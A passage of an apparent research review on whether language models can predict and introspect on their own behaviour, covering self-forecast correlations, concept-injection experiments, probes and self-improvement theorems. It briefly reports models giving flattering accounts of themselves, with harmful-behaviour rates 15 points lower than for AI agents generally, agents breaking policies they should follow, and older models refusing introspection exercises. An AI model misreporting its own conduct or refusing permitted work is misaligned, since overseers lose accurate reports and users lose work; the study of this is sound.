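| A separate model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
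| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, with rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general.

Where all models behave alike, a weak self-prediction result is little evidence of poor self-knowledge, because a model has nothing specific to itself to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a test of general knowledge was specific to the model, compared with up to 97% in tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. On the two policy tests, the model's forecasts about itself correlated with its behavior at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02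 for forecasts about AI agents in general. But other models' forecasts about themselves reached 0.24 and 0.21, so the model's answers were no better a guide to its behavior than other models' answers. These forecasts were also harder to make, since the model saw only the start of a long interaction.

### Reports about the inside of the network

A self-model can also describe how a system reaches its decisions. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to features of the options, such as twice as much weight to a flat's size as to its rent. The models could then report these weights accurately. Common sense about flats would not have given them the right answers, because the weights were random. Further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about decisions they had not learned in this way.

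Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this experiment has strong controls, but point out that a model could have stored a description of its weights during training. The model would then report the weights without observing any decision as it happens. For predicting choices, a correct stored description is as useful as a fresh observation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can observe its own processing as it happens by altering its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. To represent the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary text from its activations on a text in capitals. Adding this difference to the activations during a conversation injects the concept without changing the text. The model then had to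 report whether it noticed an injected thought.

In the capitals example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected concept related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, or stage of processing.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, and an experimenter can make that account false by altering them.

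According to Singh and colleagues, a model may pass the injection test just by detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models might have done better.

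Researchers have re-examined experiments in which a model has to predict labels computed from its activations. In one, Llama 3 70B chose correctly among three labels 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only two names from the prompt reached 50%, so success at the task does not require access to the activations.

Singh and colleagues count a network as introspecting only if it contains a representation of its own state, in addition to the state itself. A correct report alone cannot establish this. Lindsey sets a similar condition and acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it. A network does not have to meet this standard to predict itself accurately. A prediction made by computing the answer early would be just as good, though Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection.

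### Information that the model holds but does not report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues distinguish what a model's activations contain from what the model reports. They had a model read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

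| Stage of training (OLMo 3 32B) | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or parts of words | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released version | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model held the information in an easily readable form, but its answers did not reflect it. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because each probe learned from 288 examples labelled with the right answer, while the model received none.

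The probe also identified the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials before the network had any training. A network with random parameters has no self-knowledge in any useful sense, so a readable trace is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The scores also vary with the details of the test. When Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer of the released model, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) says that one reason models report so little of what goes on inside them is that they never encounter descriptions of their own internal states during ordinary training. For example, some networks contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. If a layer has 256 experts, a model asked which one its router ranked highest for the word "cat" would be right by chance about once in 256 attempts.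 The network contains the right answer, but ordinary training doesn't connect it to the question.

Geiping trained models to report what was happening inside them, using true answers that a program read from the network as it ran. The models learned to report routing decisions and other internal quantities, such as how uncertain their next-word prediction was, without losing other abilities. The result is strong evidence that lack of training, rather than a barrier in the network, explains at least part of why models don't normally report these quantities.

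Any privileged access a model has to its own internal states may not do much for forecasts of its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that a system trained to interpret a model's activations usually works better if it starts as a copy of that model, which is some evidence for privileged access. But the review also cites an experiment in which tools for reading activations were no more helpful for predicting a model's behaviour than transcripts of its conversations.

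### Whether self-knowledge grows with capability

Lindsey found that the two most capable models in the study did best overall, which suggests that introspection improves as models become more capable, though the pattern was not regular. Some older models tended to refuse introspection exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better, so the scores partly reflect how often models refuse.

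Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no more accurate in their reports about themselves. The difference in correlation was 0.02, well within the margin of error. In tests by Naphade and colleagues, the largest open model, with 405 billion parameters, had the lowest average score, 55.8%, while one with 70 billion parameters scored 66.7%.

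The studies may disagree mostly because they measure different abilities. Lindsey's models had to detect a disturbance as it happened, and Rubin and colleagues likewise found that a model's reports of disturbances improved greatly during training. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to estimate how often they would do something across many situations. A network can get better at detecting disturbances without acquiring a more accurate record of its habits.

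Geiping compares earlier studies that trained models to report on themselves by checking four conditions. The report should be about the model making it, about that model's current version, about an internal state, and about a state that arises in normal operation. None of the studies fully meets all four. Until one test covers several abilities in the same series of models, self-knowledge cannot be treated as a single quantity that grows.

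### Whether lasting self-improvement needs introspection

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can describe and simulate the part it improves. They support this conjecture with theorems about programs that contain their own description, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and output a changed version. If the conjecture is right, the mixed evidence on self-prediction also bears on whether language models can keep improving themselves.

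According to one theorem, such a program can eventually turn into any other program. In the proof, the program accepts every change and goes through all possible texts in order of length until it reaches the target. With 100 possible characters, reaching a text as long as Counter's could take about $10^{400}$ steps. The changes along the way need not be improvements.

Another theorem is meant to show that introspection is necessary. Suppose a system can compute and carry out any edit to any part of itself without being given its own text. Zhang and colleagues consider an edit that changes nothing. For this edit, the system must output its entire text, so it must contain a complete description of itself and some machinery for expanding that description into the full text.

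This argument works for a system that writes out a complete successor every time. But a system that edits itself in place can change one line without reproducing the others, as a word processor does, so an edit that changes nothing requires no output. Even where the argument works, it shows that the system has a description of itself, not that it can simulate itself. A system can also improve itself without being able to rewrite every part, since a better version of one part may be enough.

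The rest of the case is an analogy with von Neumann's self-building machine, which needs its blueprint because it has to build its successor from loose parts. A computer can copy a program's file whether or not the program has any model of itself.

Zhang and colleagues also point to systems that stopped improving. Models that revise their own answers tend to level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often fail to correct their reasoning, or even make it worse. A better self-model would not necessarily help, because even if a model correctly forecasts that it will answer 17, that forecast doesn't show whether 17 is right.

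Tests provide that information. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by testing changed versions, without forecasting its own behaviour. This does not refute the conjecture, because people had supplied the tests and the language model. Zhang and colleagues add that an outside reward replaces only the judge, and that a system still needs access to its own code to make a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had this access because they could read their code as ordinary files.

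How much the conjecture requires depends on what counts as simulation. Suppose a program makes two versions of its sorting routine, times both and keeps the faster one. It needs no human judge and no advance information about which version is faster. If running a changed copy for a limited time counts as simulating oneself, as the formal definition seems to allow, this program already introspects, and the conjecture requires little more than the ability to try things out. If simulation instead means forecasting the result without a trial, the theorems do not show that forecasting is necessary, and the sorting program can complete at least one round of improvement without it.

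### Errors that no theorem requires

The contrarian program can make a forecast false only because it receives the forecast, and most of these experiments have no such feedback. When Binder and colleagues ask whether a model's continuation will be even, the run that produces the continuation never receives the forecast. For any finite set of prompts at temperature 0, a table could list every correct forecast, so a score of 100% is logically possible. The models' errors on such questions come from what they learned and what their training connected to their answers.

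The same is true of the reports about grammar. A network that has computed the probabilities of two sentences only has to compare them to report which is higher, and no theorem prevents it from learning to do this. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, chance limits how accurate a forecast can be, because a model's measured rate varies from one sample to the next. Even after they accounted for this, forecasts made from the exact questions achieved, in the median case, only 27% of the correlation that a perfect forecaster could have reached.

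A model probably cannot always predict immediately what it would conclude after long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain that a standard network performs only a limited amount of computation before each word it outputs, and that writing out intermediate steps lets it do much more. The particular dilemmas in the experiments may still be predictable immediately. The limit matters less outside the laboratory, where a model can write its answer first, read the property from it and be right every time at temperature 0. Experimenters forbid this because they want to know what the model can do without running itself.

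The network can't report its complete state, for practical reasons and perhaps for logical ones. The released OLMo model passes about 330,000 numbers from layer to layer for each word or part of a word, and writing them out would make it compute many more. But naming one of nine sentences takes just over three bits, and naming one of 256 experts takes eight, so these reports are small enough to be exact.

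Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, which is an indirect form of feedback. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a model on records of its behaviour, its forecasts improved but its behaviour also changed, so its forecasts partly described the model as it was before training. Binder and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing forecasts with the behaviour of the already trained model. Geiping generated the correct answers from the current version of the network throughout training. It is unclear whether repeated remeasuring and retraining would eventually produce a description that stays accurate, but none of these experiments rules it out.

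When a model states a prediction about its own behavior in a conversation, the prediction becomes part of its context and can directly influence what it does next. For example, a user might tell the model to predict whether its next reply will be "yes" or "no", and then to give the other reply. If the model follows the second instruction, its prediction will be false, regardless of its training or how well it can read its own activations.
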